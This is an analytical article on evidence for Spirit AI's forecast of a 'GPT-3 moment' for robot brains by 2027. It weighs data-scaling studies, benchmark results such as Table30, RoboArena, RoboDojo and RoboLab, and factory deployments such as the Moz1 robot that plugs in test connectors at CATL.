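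The evidence behind the curve is unusually solid for robotics. The team recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held UMI grippers and ran real robots more than 15,000 times, with testers scoring each step. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per place. Using that recipe, four people spent one afternoon recording two new tasks in 32 places. In eight new places, the robots then succeeded in 87.5% of attempts at folding towels and 90% of attempts at unplugging chargers.

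However, each model in the study could do only one task and took no instructions. The paper doesn't study new tasks because they would require data from thousands of tasks. It therefore supports the idea that variety helps a robot do a familiar job in a new kitchen, but it doesn't show whether variety helps a robot do a job it hasn't been taught, as Gao's GPT-3 milestone requires.

### From a curve to a date

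A scaling law on its own contains no dates. To get from one to "mid-2027", a forecaster would also need:

- a curve for the right ability, which here is making a reasonable attempt at an ordinary spoken request
- the level on that curve that counts as the milestone
- an estimate of how fast useful data will grow
- some reason to think the curve continues beyond the range that anyone has tested

Even with all of these, the date would be sensitive to *α*. Suppose a robot fails half the time in September 2026, the milestone is a failure rate of 20%, and the data grows fivefold each year. If *α* is 0.68, as in the mouse task, the robot reaches the milestone in ten months, around July 2027. If *α* is 0.30, it takes until the summer of 2028. A company can't safely use a value of *α* from someone else's experiment. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* found power laws in both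 imitation learning and world models, but the coefficients depended heavily on design choices such as the tokenizer.

In his quoted remarks, Gao doesn't cite a curve of this kind.

### Spirit AI's test of dirty data

In January 2026, Spirit AI compared scripted ("clean") and unscripted ("dirty") training data in a post titled "Clean Data Is the Enemy of Great Robot Foundation Models". Its engineers pretrained one model on scripted demonstrations and another on the same amount of unscripted data. A single unscripted session might include grasping, twisting, opening a container and using both hands together. The engineers then trained both models on new tasks and tracked their validation error. This measures how far a model's predicted movements are from a person's in recordings held out of training. The model pretrained on unscripted data learned the new tasks faster and ended with a lower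 error.

That title goes well beyond the result. Spirit AI reported no success rates on real robots for this comparison, and Gao's earlier paper, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, gives good reason to want them. In that paper, one version of a water-pouring model had a lower validation error than another (0.0049 versus 0.0060) but scored worse on the robot (0.72 versus 0.90). In a different experiment in the same paper, the error tracked real performance almost perfectly. Nobody could tell in advance whether the error would track performance, so the team kept it mainly as a way to spot obviously broken models.

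The comparison also can't show which feature of the messy data helped. Unscripted sessions contain more kinds of task and more objects, transitions between actions, and recoveries from mistakes. A company that wrote scripts for a thousand different tasks would get some of that variety and still have clean data.

"Dirty" is a slightly misleading word because Spirit AI checks its recordings closely. What people do in them is messy, but the company wants the measurements to be precise.

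### Which kinds of variety help

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, tested some of these ingredients separately on real robots. They drew three pretraining sets from more than a million recordings that Agibot had made with one type of robot, each set a tenth of the total. They pretrained a model on each set, then trained all three in the same way on four tasks: wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich.

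| Pretraining set | What it lacked | Average score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from a tenth of the scenes | Variety of places | 0.33 |
| The tenth of tasks most relevant to the test | Variety of skills | 0.36 |
| A tenth of the recordings from every task | Nothing in particular | 0.46 |

The varied set gave better results even though a smaller share of its recordings showed the skills in the test (59%, against 71% in the set of relevant tasks). This supports Gao's view better than Spirit AI's own experiment does, because the scores come from robots doing the tasks.

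The same study found that one kind of messiness, variation in operators' speed, does harm. It can make two recordings of the same reach look quite different, so the model has to learn a difference that doesn't matter. When Shi and colleagues corrected for speed, performance rose by 15%, which they equate to having 2.5 times as much pretraining data. They kept differences in route, such as passing an object on the left or the right, because those are useful alternatives. Gao's 2024 paper similarly advises collectors to standardize how they move and how long they take. That is harder in an unscripted recording session, so a company that follows Gao's slogan may have to correct the timing afterwards.

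To test the effect of variety, Black and colleagues at Physical Intelligence post-trained versions of their π0.5 model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations in homes, keeping the number of training examples equal. Average performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. The 104-location model did about as well as a model trained in the test homes, though each score is based on ten trials per task.

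But the household recordings weren't enough by themselves. Models trained without the broad pretraining did much worse, including one trained directly on data from the test homes. In the first phase of π0.5's full training, 97.6% of the examples came from fixed arms, laboratory robots, the web and other sources besides mobile robots doing housework. When the researchers removed the data from other robots, performance dropped considerably.

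This conflicts less than it might seem with Shi and colleagues' finding that a model pretrained on a single type of robot can adapt well to others. Physical Intelligence's other robots had also worked in other places and on other tasks, so removing their recordings removed much of that variety. It isn't clear that the different bodies were what helped.

More variety doesn't always help, either. OpenVLA, an open robot model, performed better after its developers removed DROID, a dataset recorded in 564 scenes across 52 buildings. *What Matters in Learning from Large-Scale Datasets for Robot Manipulation* (Saxena, 2025) reports that selecting the relevant recordings from existing datasets beat other ways of training on them by up to 70%. Camera angles and the arrangement of objects mattered most. A company with a huge, messy collection may therefore do best by training on a well-chosen part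 of it.

### What Xiaomi got from more hours

Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which appeared in July 2026, is the best public test of whether more data makes robots better. Xiaomi pretrained the finished model on more than 100,000 hours of UMI data, but because its computing budget was limited, it measured the effect of scale on only about 20,000 hours. Its engineers pretrained models on different fractions of that data and gave each the same post-training on robot recordings. They then tested the models on storing shoes, packing a bag, organizing a table and tidying a sofa. All four tasks had been in the post-training data, but the rooms and objects were new.

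Without pretraining on movement data, the robot succeeded 26% of the time. Pretraining on an eighth of the data raised this to 53%, half the data to 69%, and all of it to 75%. The failure rates fit a power law with *α* of about 0.30, so each doubling of the data removes about a fifth of the remaining failures. The table extends this curve.

| Pretraining data | Failure rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
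| 2,500 hours | 47% | Measured |
| 10,000 hours | 31% | Measured |
| 20,000 hours | 25% | Measured |
| 100,000 hours | 15% | Extrapolated |
| 1 million hours | 8% | Extrapolated |
| 10 million hours | 4% | Extrapolated |

The curve is based on only three points, so the lower half of the table could easily be wrong. If it is roughly right, a robot trained on Spirit AI's target of a million hours of data would succeed at familiar chores in unfamiliar rooms about nine times out of ten, which would be very useful. But a failure rate of 1%, which a factory might want, would take about 800 million hours, so companies will need some other way to reach it.

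Xiaomi also tested how quickly the finished model learns new tasks: packing a phone, loading laundry, refilling a printer and packing a box. With 36 hours of demonstrations, an average of nine hours per task, it succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts (75%), ten at each task, compared with 16 of 40 (40%) for π0.5. The gap is too large to be luck, though the two models differ in design as well as in data. Quadrupling the demonstrations to 144 hours improved results for every model Xiaomi tested.

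These results are encouraging for teaching a robot a particular job, but less relevant to a robot that has to attempt whatever someone asks. On one simulated kitchen benchmark, the model completed 80% of the simple tasks in its training but only 32% of longer tasks that combined steps in ways it hadn't seen.

The measurement closest to Gao's milestone is in the older π0.5 study. Black and colleagues told the robot to put particular objects away, and recorded separately whether it went for the right object and whether it put that object in the right place. Going for the right object is much of what a "reasonable attempt" means. Both measures rose steadily with the number of training locations, but more slowly for kinds of object that the robot data had never included. The instructions were all of one simple type, but a company could run the same test with a much wider range of requests. If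 it repeated the test as its data grew, it could plot how performance improves with more data, which it needs to support a forecast with a date.

### When video of people starts to help

Head-worn cameras are the cheapest way to record people at work, so it matters whether robots can learn from the footage. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues found in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* that robots can, but only after training on varied robot data.

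The researchers pretrained versions of a model on 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the variety in their robot data. They then post-trained each version twice, once with robot recordings alone and once with human recordings added. The tests required something that only the human recordings had shown. For instance, the robots had practised putting eggs into cartons, but only people had sorted the eggs by colour.

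Adding human recordings gave no benefit to the versions with 0 or 25% of the variety. At 75 and 100% the benefit was clear. These are the results for the full π0.5 model, which had also learned from many other types of robot:

| Task | What only people had shown | Robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen in the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home in the test | 25% | 50% |
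| Clearing a table | New kinds of object | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows show success rates, and the others show the share of objects or eggs that the robot put in the right place. The robot trained without human data placed 57% of the eggs correctly, which is close to chance.

Kareer and colleagues think that varied pretraining teaches the model to represent a hand and a gripper similarly when they do the same thing. Their analysis supports this, since the model's internal activity for human and robot recordings overlapped more as the pretraining became more varied.

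The human data was just 14 hours of video recorded for the purpose, with people repeating each task and keeping their hands in view. Video from the villagers who shell peanuts with cameras on their heads is much messier, and its value for training is still uncertain. The result also complicates forecasting. Anyone extrapolating from the first two versions would have concluded that human video was useless. If other abilities appear as abruptly, a robot brain could reach the GPT-3 milestone sooner than it would with steady progress, or stay short of it until its developers find what is missing.

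### Generalist AI's larger experiment

The American company Generalist AI had far more data than Xiaomi when it looked for scaling laws. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings. After further training on a given set of tasks, its error followed this power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

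*L* is the validation error, *D* is the number of recorded movements in the pretraining data, and *D_c* and *α* are constants fitted to each set of tasks. The law held only for sufficiently large models. A model with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

Generalist AI also measured success rates on real robots, using evaluators who didn't know which model they were watching. More pretraining data led to higher success rates, even when the robot had only 5.6 hours of data for the tasks. The best results, up to 99%, came from combining all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task data, which suggests that broad data doesn't yet replace training on the specific task.

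A less prominent result in the same post bears on dirty data. Generalist AI compared data its suppliers had collected for specific tasks with data from people doing anything they liked. With one supplier, the free-form data gave a validation error 0.6 to 1% lower than the task-specific data. When the company mixed free-form data with a more structured kind, the error was 2 to 3% higher than with the task-specific data. The mixture did better on another measure, which reflects how closely a model sticks to movements that people really make. Generalist AI concluded that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but these differences are small, and they don't suggest that clean data is harmful.

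The company has kept adding data, and by April 2026 it had more than half a million hours, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. In August it released a model that can copy a task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, without changing its weights. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* gives an average success rate of 59%, which rises to 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task. The ten tasks were short and simple, such as opening a jar or unzipping a pencil pouch. tbreak reports that the company hadn't trained the model for this ability, which emerged during eight months of pretraining.

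GPT-3 became famous for learning from examples in its prompt. Radical Ventures, which has invested in Generalist AI, reported that researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere were calling GEN-1.5 the "GPT-3 moment for robotics". By that definition, the milestone had already arrived a month before Gao made his forecast that it would come in 2027. His definition is harder to meet in one respect, because the robot has to carry out a spoken request without a demonstration. GEN-1.5 is still the most encouraging evidence for his forecast, because it shows a new and general ability emerging from more physical data.

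### Luo Jianlan's objection

Luo Jianlan, the chief scientist of Agibot, thinks that robotics companies are wrong to copy the scaling laws of language models. He trained at Berkeley and worked at Google DeepMind before returning to China, and he set out his case in an interview with 36Kr (Cheng, in *Robotics will not get its “GPT moment” by following LLMs*). It runs like this:

1. In language models, the loss during pretraining has a fairly stable relation to what the model can do, so a developer can predict ability from loss.
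2. A robot model's loss measures how well it fits recordings that already exist.
3. A working robot meets things that the recordings don't contain, such as unexpected contact, rare situations, differences between machines and the results of its own mistakes.
4. Its loss can therefore fall without any rise in its success rate at work.
5. So developers should judge progress by results in deployment, rather than by hours of data or loss.

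Luo thinks that real recordings have to be the foundation, and that there are still far too few of them, especially ones that include failures and corrections. In his view, most companies that call their work pretraining are actually adapting an existing open model to particular tasks. He says nobody can yet calculate how much data general ability requires. To work in every home, a robot might need recordings from tens of millions of households, or 10,000 households might be enough if companies combine the recordings with other methods.

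His alternative is a loop between deployment and training. Companies put many robots to work in places such as convenience stores, the robots send back data on what happened, and the model improves, which makes it worthwhile to deploy more robots. Agibot has been building the parts of this loop. SOP is a system that moves data from working robots to the cloud and updates the model, LWD is a method for learning on the job, and a world model could, for example, reject a reach that would sweep an egg off a table.

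Luo also proposes checking whether the loop is working by tracking how much new data the robot needs to adapt to each new site. It may need a lot for the first 20 stores, but should need almost none by the hundredth.

### How well the evidence answers him

Luo is right that falling loss isn't enough, as Gao's water-pouring models showed. In *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame the mismatch between loss and performance on small errors that build up as the robot moves. When they added reinforcement learning on real robots, the success rate on long tasks such as folding a shirt rose by up to 15 percentage points. OpenDriveLab, which worked on Agibot's data, adds in *Open-sourcing GO-1* (2025) that a deployed robot depends on its hardware setup and the rest of the system as well as on accurate predictions.

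Spirit AI's dirty-data experiment doesn't address his point, because it measured only error and learning speed. The same is true of Generalist AI's formula and its comparison of data suppliers.

Other results answer part of his objection. Xiaomi's success rates on real robots in unfamiliar rooms rose as it added pretraining data. Generalist AI found the same in blind tests, and Shi and colleagues found that more varied data improved real performance even when the amount of data was held fixed. So in practice, more and better-chosen recordings usually make robots more successful, even if loss doesn't reliably predict by how much. Some of that improvement probably carries over to work for paying customers.

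None of these experiments is a deployment, though. Ten attempts with a researcher standing by show little about how a robot will perform in its third month in a shop, when the lighting has changed and a customer has left a pram in the aisle. They also don't show that adapting a robot gets easier from one site to the next. Xiaomi's nine hours per task and Generalist AI's five minutes suggest that pretraining can make new jobs easier to teach, which is close to what Luo wants, but both improvements came from data that people collected on purpose.

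Luo's loop has less published evidence than the approach he criticizes. In the interview he described the hundredth store as an ideal and gave no figures for the stores so far. The loop also needs robots good enough to deploy, which the large datasets are meant to produce. His colleague Yao Maoqing, who runs Agibot's data subsidiary, seems to be counting on those datasets.

The two approaches also suit different parts of Gao's forecast. A robot that learns on the job in convenience stores should become very good at that work, and Luo thinks a team could get this cycle going within 12 to 18 months. That would make Gao's dates for factories and shops easier to meet. It would help much less with a robot that has to attempt almost anything a person asks, because convenience store work doesn't include tasks such as folding shirts.

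## How well do robots perform today?

Spirit AI's robots have reached a 90% success rate on "simple tasks in structured living-room environments", according to BNN Bloomberg. Both versions of the Reuters interview include this one measure of performance, but neither names the tasks, gives the number of attempts or explains how much the rooms varied.

Any of these details could change what the figure means. Putting a cushion back on a sofa and plugging in a lamp might both count as simple, but plugging in the lamp is far harder for a robot. Nine successes in ten attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of about 60% to 98%, and 90 in 100 with about 83% to 94%. "Structured" usually means that the furniture and objects are roughly where the robot expects them. If the robot had also trained in the same room, its job would be easier still.

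In *Spirit AI founder sees robot brain breakthrough by 2027*, Gao Yang acknowledges that robots are still weak at fine movements, such as unscrewing a bottle cap, and at tasks they haven't seen before. Unscrewing a cap is hard because one hand has to steady the bottle while the other repeatedly grips, twists and lets go. Unseen tasks matter more for his forecast, because the GPT-3 milestone is about handling requests that nobody prepared the robot for. A high success rate on simple and possibly rehearsed tasks is therefore weak evidence that the milestone is near.

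### Ten tasks in a row

A robot with a 90% success rate would still fail often in regular use. If failures are unrelated, it would complete ten tasks in a row only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

| Success rate per task | Chance of ten successes in a row | Expected failures in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 100 |
| 95% | 60% | 50 |
| 99% | 90% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 1 |

A robot that fails one task in ten would have to cut that to about one in a hundred to complete a list of ten tasks nine times out of ten. It would still fail about ten times in 1,000 attempts. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does. Picking up ten dropped socks takes a minute, but few people would keep a robot that had dropped ten full wine glasses.

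Failures are often related. A robot that can do everything except unscrew caps might average 90% success on individual tasks, but fail every task list that includes opening a bottle and finish all the others.

### Thirty tasks on a table

The testing platform RoboChallenge gives a much more detailed picture. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025), who describe it in *RoboChallenge*, set it up at the Chinese robotics company Dexmal with help from the AI platform Hugging Face. Its first benchmark, Table30, consists of 30 tabletop tasks, such as stacking bowls, folding a dishcloth, watering a plant and plugging in network cables. The tests use four kinds of real robot, three with one arm and one with two. Each model tries each task ten times, for a total of 300 attempts.

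Developers receive up to 1,000 demonstrations of each task and can train on them before the test. For its baseline, Dexmal trained a separate version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 for every task, which typically took a day on a machine with eight graphics processors. This baseline succeeded 42.67% of the time. In January 2026, Spirit v1.5 took first place with 50.33%, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026). Spirit v1.5 had 151 successes and the baseline had 128, a difference that is probably too big to be luck.

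Results are much worse when one model has to learn many tasks at once. When volunteers trained π0.5 on a mixture of tasks, with about 50 demonstrations of each, its success rate fell to 17.67%. By February another model, DM0, had reached 37.3%, apparently under the same rules, according to Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*. This kind of training is closer to what Gao is forecasting, though the models have still practised every task in the test.

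Chen (2026), in *RoboChallenge Annual Report*, breaks down the results by type of task. These were the best success rates in January:

| Type of task | Best success rate | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up an object and putting it somewhere | 85% | Spirit v1.5 |
| Using things with hinges or racks | 68.3% | Spirit v1.5 |
| Sorting different objects into different places | 52% | π0.5 |
| Remembering which step comes next | 40% | wall-oss-v0.1 |
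| Handling soft objects | 13.3% | Not named |

The 85% makes Spirit AI's own figure of 90% believable if "simple tasks" means picking things up and putting them down. It also suggests the figure would have been much lower if the tasks had included folding towels.

One task was to press a pink, a blue and a green button in that order. This takes hardly any dexterity, but π0.5 failed all ten attempts, even after training on that task alone. The buttons look the same before and after the robot presses them, so a model that uses only the current image can't determine which to press next. Spirit AI gave v1.6 a memory to handle such problems.

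Scores have risen quickly. Chen put the best model's success rate at about 60% in May, and 智东西 reported a best rate of close to 70% by mid-November. The lowest failure rate fell from 57% to a little over 30% in thirteen months. If it keeps falling at the same proportional rate, it will be about 22% by the end of June 2027. That would be impressive, but it would still measure performance on tasks the robots had practised.

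### How the tester can change the score

Yakefu and colleagues found that the same model could score 0% or 100% on the same task, depending on how people ran the test. They compared three kinds of tester. People who had recorded the training data tried to place the objects as they had before. Newcomers worked only from the written instructions, and their results were less stable. The models' developers got the best results, because they noticed where the robot tended to succeed and put the objects there.

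RoboChallenge now overlays a faint picture of the correct starting arrangement on the live camera image, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. This makes the comparison fairer, but the pictures come from the same recording sessions as the training data, so the robot always starts from a familiar kind of scene.

The living-room figure also calls for caution. If Spirit AI's engineers placed the objects themselves, they could have unintentionally favoured easy positions.

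RoboChallenge has a loophole too. Each model runs on its developer's computer, which receives the camera images and sends back movement commands. Dexmal can't check which model is running or whether a person is helping, so it relies on developers to be honest and publish their models. Spirit AI did release v1.5, so others can check its result.

### Blind comparisons in any room

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing arbitrary requests. An evaluator at a university receives two models without being told their names, arranges any scene, types any instruction, and runs both models from the same starting position. The evaluator then scores each model's progress on the task, chooses the better one and explains why. The first study covered seven models and 612 comparisons at seven institutions.

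Nobody trains the models for the particular task or room, which is a big advantage over Table30. The study uses a much narrower range of hardware, though. Every test used the same type of single arm with a two-fingered gripper, on a movable table. This robot can't hold a bottle with one hand and open it with the other, or walk to the fridge.

Software turns the evaluators' choices into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. Nvidia, which helped develop RoboArena, calls them Elo scores. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win with this probability:

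P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In June 2026, Spirit v1.6 had 1,924 points on RoboArena, Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy had 1,881 and Nvidia's DreamZero had 1,763, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. If RoboArena uses the usual Elo scale, these leads of 43 and 161 points mean that Spirit v1.6 should beat Cosmos3-Nano-Policy about 56% of the time and DreamZero about 72% of the time.

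A 56% win rate would need about 250 direct comparisons to stand out clearly from chance, but Spirit AI's position rested on few tests. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered to evaluate models often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. RoboArena then began marking models with few results, including Spirit AI's. It is safer to say that the two companies were roughly level, although the headline "Tops Nvidia" described the table accurately.

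The ratings also don't measure how often either model succeeds. If both robots drop the cup, the evaluator may prefer the one that dropped it closer to the sink. So a model could lead RoboArena and still fail most of its tasks.

### Lower scores on harder tests

Spirit v1.5 did very badly on RoboDojo, a newer benchmark with both real and simulated tasks. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (2026) analyses the results of models that were on the RoboDojo leaderboard by 3 July. On the real robots, π0.5 came first with a success rate of only 17.06%, and Spirit v1.5 came last with zero. Spirit v1.5 also came last of 16 models in the simulated tasks, at 1.74%.

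First place on one benchmark guarantees little about performance on another. A model that led Table30 in January had, surprisingly, completed none of the tasks in another real-world set by July. Differences in how well each model was adapted to RoboDojo's robots may partly explain the result, which doesn't cover Spirit v1.6.

RoboDojo's simulated tasks test precision, memory, generalisation and the ability to finish long tasks. At the start of August, the best model, Galaxea's G0.5, succeeded in 14.88% of its attempts and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in 13.93%, according to *XPolicyLab* (2026). In Xiaomi's own tests, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had succeeded 75% of the time after about nine hours of demonstrations for each new task. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but a company usually chooses tasks that its robot has some chance of completing.

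*XPolicyLab* also includes results from RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. Each model tries the same 50 tasks in clean and randomized scenes, which shows how changes in the surroundings affect its performance.

| Model | Clean scenes | Randomized scenes |
|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 77.8% | 1.9% |
| Spatial Forcing | 77.2% | 9.5% |
| π0.5 | 70.7% | 46.0% |
| X-VLA | 68.0% | 20.9% |

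FastWAM leads in clean scenes but is almost useless in randomized ones. π0.5 comes third in clean scenes but does far better than FastWAM in randomized ones, so it is the better choice for a robot in an unfamiliar building. Physical Intelligence released π0.5 in 2025, and it still does well on many of these tests. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* attributes this to π0.5's training on tens of thousands of hours of good robot data, which many newer competitors lack.

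### Language models that direct robots

The most striking result of late 2026 comes from RoboLab, Nvidia's simulated benchmark of 120 tasks, mostly picking things up and putting them somewhere. These were some of the entries in early December:

| Rank | Model | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AMP1 | Agentic language model | 86.0% |
| 2 | SenseNova-RoboRSI | Agentic language model | 57.1% |
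| 4 | BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 49.2% |
| 5 | Praxis-1 | World-action model | 46.2% |
| 8 | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | World-action model | 36.8% |
| 11 | π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% |
| 12 | DreamZero | World-action model | 25.7% |

An agentic language model is, roughly, a model that works through a job step by step, deciding what the robot should do and checking what happened. It is a much more capable version of the separate planner that many developers had abandoned in favour of a single network. AMP1 succeeded in 2,579 of 3,000 attempts, so chance can't explain its lead. It completed 79.1% of the complex tasks, compared with 13.5% for π0.5.

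Nvidia reports that models rank in a similar order in RoboLab and in RoboArena's real tests, so the table gives some evidence of how models compare on real robots. Their success rates could still differ. AMP1 also uses depth measurements, which are usually cleaner in simulation than when a real camera views a transparent object such as a wine glass, so it may not complete 86% of the same tasks on a real table.

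The table does help interpret the RoboArena ratings. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, which was rated nearly level with Spirit v1.6 in June, completes little more than a third of RoboLab's tasks.

Other developers are getting good results from the same approach. On 2 December, a Chinese company with roots at Tsinghua University announced that its system, PoliAct, had reached 75.7% on LADDER-Lite, a benchmark of long tasks. This was the highest public score, according to *75.7%！清华系具身大脑公司拿下 LADDER-Lite 最高公开成绩* (齐, 2026). Two weeks earlier, a major robotics conference in Austin had given agentic robotics its own category.

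A strong language model isn't enough by itself to make a robot good at handling objects. Robots' Last Exam, which opened to the public on 28 November, starts with ten scenes from real workplaces, including making milk tea, brewing coffee and working a till. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, two of the best general-purpose AI models in the world, both scored zero for handling objects, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). Both models could surely explain how to make milk tea, but turning the explanation into hand movements is a separate problem, which robot data is meant to solve.

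### What it takes to use a model somewhere new

Companies' demonstrations are harder to interpret than benchmarks. *Chinese Robot Startup Tackles Complexities of Household Chores* (Reuters, 2026) describes humanoids from X Square Robot slowly picking up litter and sorting flowers at a launch event in Beijing in April. But a good demonstration doesn't show how the company trained the robot or whether it could work in an uncontrolled place, as Fortune (2025) reported from an industry event.

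Competitions are better evidence, because the company doesn't set the rules. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August, Galbot won an event with a 100% score and without steering its robot remotely, according to 雷峰网's *横扫最难赛场，复核满分，银河通用无遥操出战100%夺冠* (2026). This shows an autonomous robot can be very reliable at a task its developers know about in advance.

Ant Group's robotics company, Robbyant, ran a contest in November that tested whether outsiders could make its open model work. 智东西 reports that 1,855 teams entered and 15 reached the final in Shanghai. The finalists had 48 hours to adapt the model to a two-armed robot and three jobs: picking up fruit and vegetables, putting cosmetics in a transparent box, and sweeping rubbish off a table into a bin.

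Robbyant supplied 647 demonstrations, but these didn't cover every object in the test. When star fruit and green peppers appeared, teams had to steer the robot by hand to record more examples. One team added over a hundred recordings that didn't match the test well enough, and its later scores never beat its first. Other teams did better by recording only the movements and objects their robots were failing with.

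The contest is partly encouraging, since the finalists included undergraduates who had never used a real robot before. A few years ago, they could hardly have got one to do anything useful in two days. However, a person can pick up a star fruit without seeing a demonstration first. If a robot needs new recordings for an unfamiliar fruit, it will need them for many ordinary requests.

### How close robots are to attempting any request

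The best robots cannot yet do whatever a stranger asks in a new place. Understanding speech is easier than carrying out the request, and most failures happen when the robot has to handle an object, remember a step or adjust to an unfamiliar scene. No real-robot test described here combines new tasks, new rooms and a high success rate. Success rates on Table30 have reached nearly 70%, but with practised tasks and familiar scenes. RoboArena allows new tasks and rooms but gives only relative ratings.

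The RoboLab and RoboDojo results also don't include models from some of the strongest developers. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, Figure's Helix and Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 are all missing, and any of them might be ahead of the models tested. Generalist AI's 59% success rate from single demonstrations is encouraging, but a robot given only a spoken request would have no demonstration to work from.

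Gao promised only reasonable attempts, though, and robots are much closer to that. For the analysis of RoboDojo, a separate AI model estimated from the videos how far each robot got. On the real tasks, π0.5 got at least a quarter of the way in 85% of its attempts and at least halfway in 61%, although it finished only 17%. A robot that gets halfway through a job has usually gone to the right object and started doing something sensible with it.

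A test of Gao's forecast that required 80% reasonable attempts and 30% completed tasks would therefore be demanding but not absurd. If RoboDojo's figures carried over, π0.5 might come close to the first threshold and fall far short of the second. They probably wouldn't carry over fully, because a stranger's requests in an unfamiliar home would be more varied than a fixed list of benchmark tasks. But π0.5 is an old model for this field, and systems like AMP1 are much better at working out what to do next. By mid-2027, a real robot will probably be able to make a sensible attempt at most requests to pick up and move ordinary objects. Sensible attempts at folding, unscrewing and long jobs that depend on memory are much less certain.

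## Why would factories come first, and shops and hotels next?

Today's robots do best at practised tasks in familiar scenes, and a factory can offer both. At a typical workstation, the same few parts arrive at the same height, under the same lights, hundreds of times a day. Engineers can record training data at the station where the robot will work, and they can adjust the lighting if shadows cause errors. Trained staff are nearby when the robot gets stuck. The factory already counts its finished products and faults, so a manager can soon tell whether the robot is useful.

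Han Fengtao, Spirit AI's chief executive, said in his 2025 interview with KrASIA that companies could start making money from such narrowly defined jobs within two to three years. That would be 2027 or 2028, about the same period Gao Yang gave for industry.

But order and repetition help conventional automation even more. An ordinary industrial arm follows a programmed path, so it doesn't need to recognize a part that is always in the same place. Such arms are fast and precise, and they can run for years. A learned robot brain has its best chance at jobs, such as plugging in cables, that vary too much for a programmed arm but not so much that the model fails.

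### Plugging in cables at CATL

The battery maker CATL uses Spirit AI's Moz1 for the final test of battery packs at its Zhongzhou base in Luoyang. According to ChinaEVHome's *Embodied AI Robots Achieve Scaled Deployment at CATL’s Battery Production Lines* (2025), workers used to push the test connectors into each pack by hand. The connectors carry hundreds of volts, so this risked electric arcs, and the workers' speed and quality were inconsistent.

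CATL hadn't automated this step because the station handles many types of pack in small batches. The position of the sockets varies by type, and the packs don't always stop in exactly the same place. Engineers could program an arm for one type, but they would have to repeat the work for the next. The wiring harness is also flexible and bends differently each time something grips it, so the software can't work out exactly where the plug is from the arm's position alone. If the plug is slightly tilted, pushing harder may break it.

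The Moz1 uses its cameras to find the connection point, corrects its position as it moves, and adjusts how hard it pushes. CATL's photographs show the robot working without human-like hands, according to Caixin's *CATL Tests Humanoid Robots on Battery Production Lines* (2025). CATL reports that more than 99% of the connections succeed and that the robot works as fast as a skilled worker.

CATL also says the robot triples the daily workload, according to Tang in *China's CATL Deploys Embodied Intelligent Robots at Luoyang Battery Plant*. This is consistent with the claim that it works at a skilled worker's pace if the robot works 24 hours a day and the person works eight. In that case, a station that already ran three shifts would produce no more than before. CATL would gain by employing fewer people and keeping workers away from the high voltage.

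A 99% success rate is good enough here partly because failures are easy to catch and fix. A robot that made 1,000 connections a day would fail at up to ten of them. The test equipment should detect a bad connection at once, and a worker can redo it. The same rate would be unacceptable if each failure ruined a battery pack.

All these figures come from companies with an interest in the robot's success. Spirit AI gave the same success rate in its February funding announcement. CATL supplies the robot's batteries, and Borui Capital, which CATL's vice chairman Li Ping founded, has invested in Spirit AI. The claims are still plausible, because the robot does one rehearsed job and CATL would quickly notice if its packs were leaving the line untested.

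### How many of the robots are at work

CATL called this a large-scale deployment, while Caixin described it as testing. Later figures fit Caixin's description better. In September 2026, nine months after the announcement, Reuters counted only "tens" of Moz1 robots at CATL and JD.com together, as BNN Bloomberg reported.

The "several hundred" in AInauten's summary covers all of Spirit AI's robots in China, including those that run office errands. Some of them are at JD.com, so CATL's battery lines must have fewer than that.

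Spirit AI is looking beyond its own investors. In May it partnered with the German engineering company Bosch, which will supply motors and sensors. Han also hopes to benefit from Bosch's sales channels, according to CnTechPost's *Spirit AI partners with Bosch to accelerate embodied AI deployment in China* (2026).

### Robots in other factories

In Agibot's best-known factory trial, which was longer and more public than most, eight robots worked around the clock from 23 to 28 June on a tablet production line at Longcheer Technology in Nanchang. They loaded, unloaded and moved the products to within a millimetre. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* also reports a 100% success rate in telling good products from faulty ones. That figure doesn't measure how often the robots dropped or misplaced a tablet.

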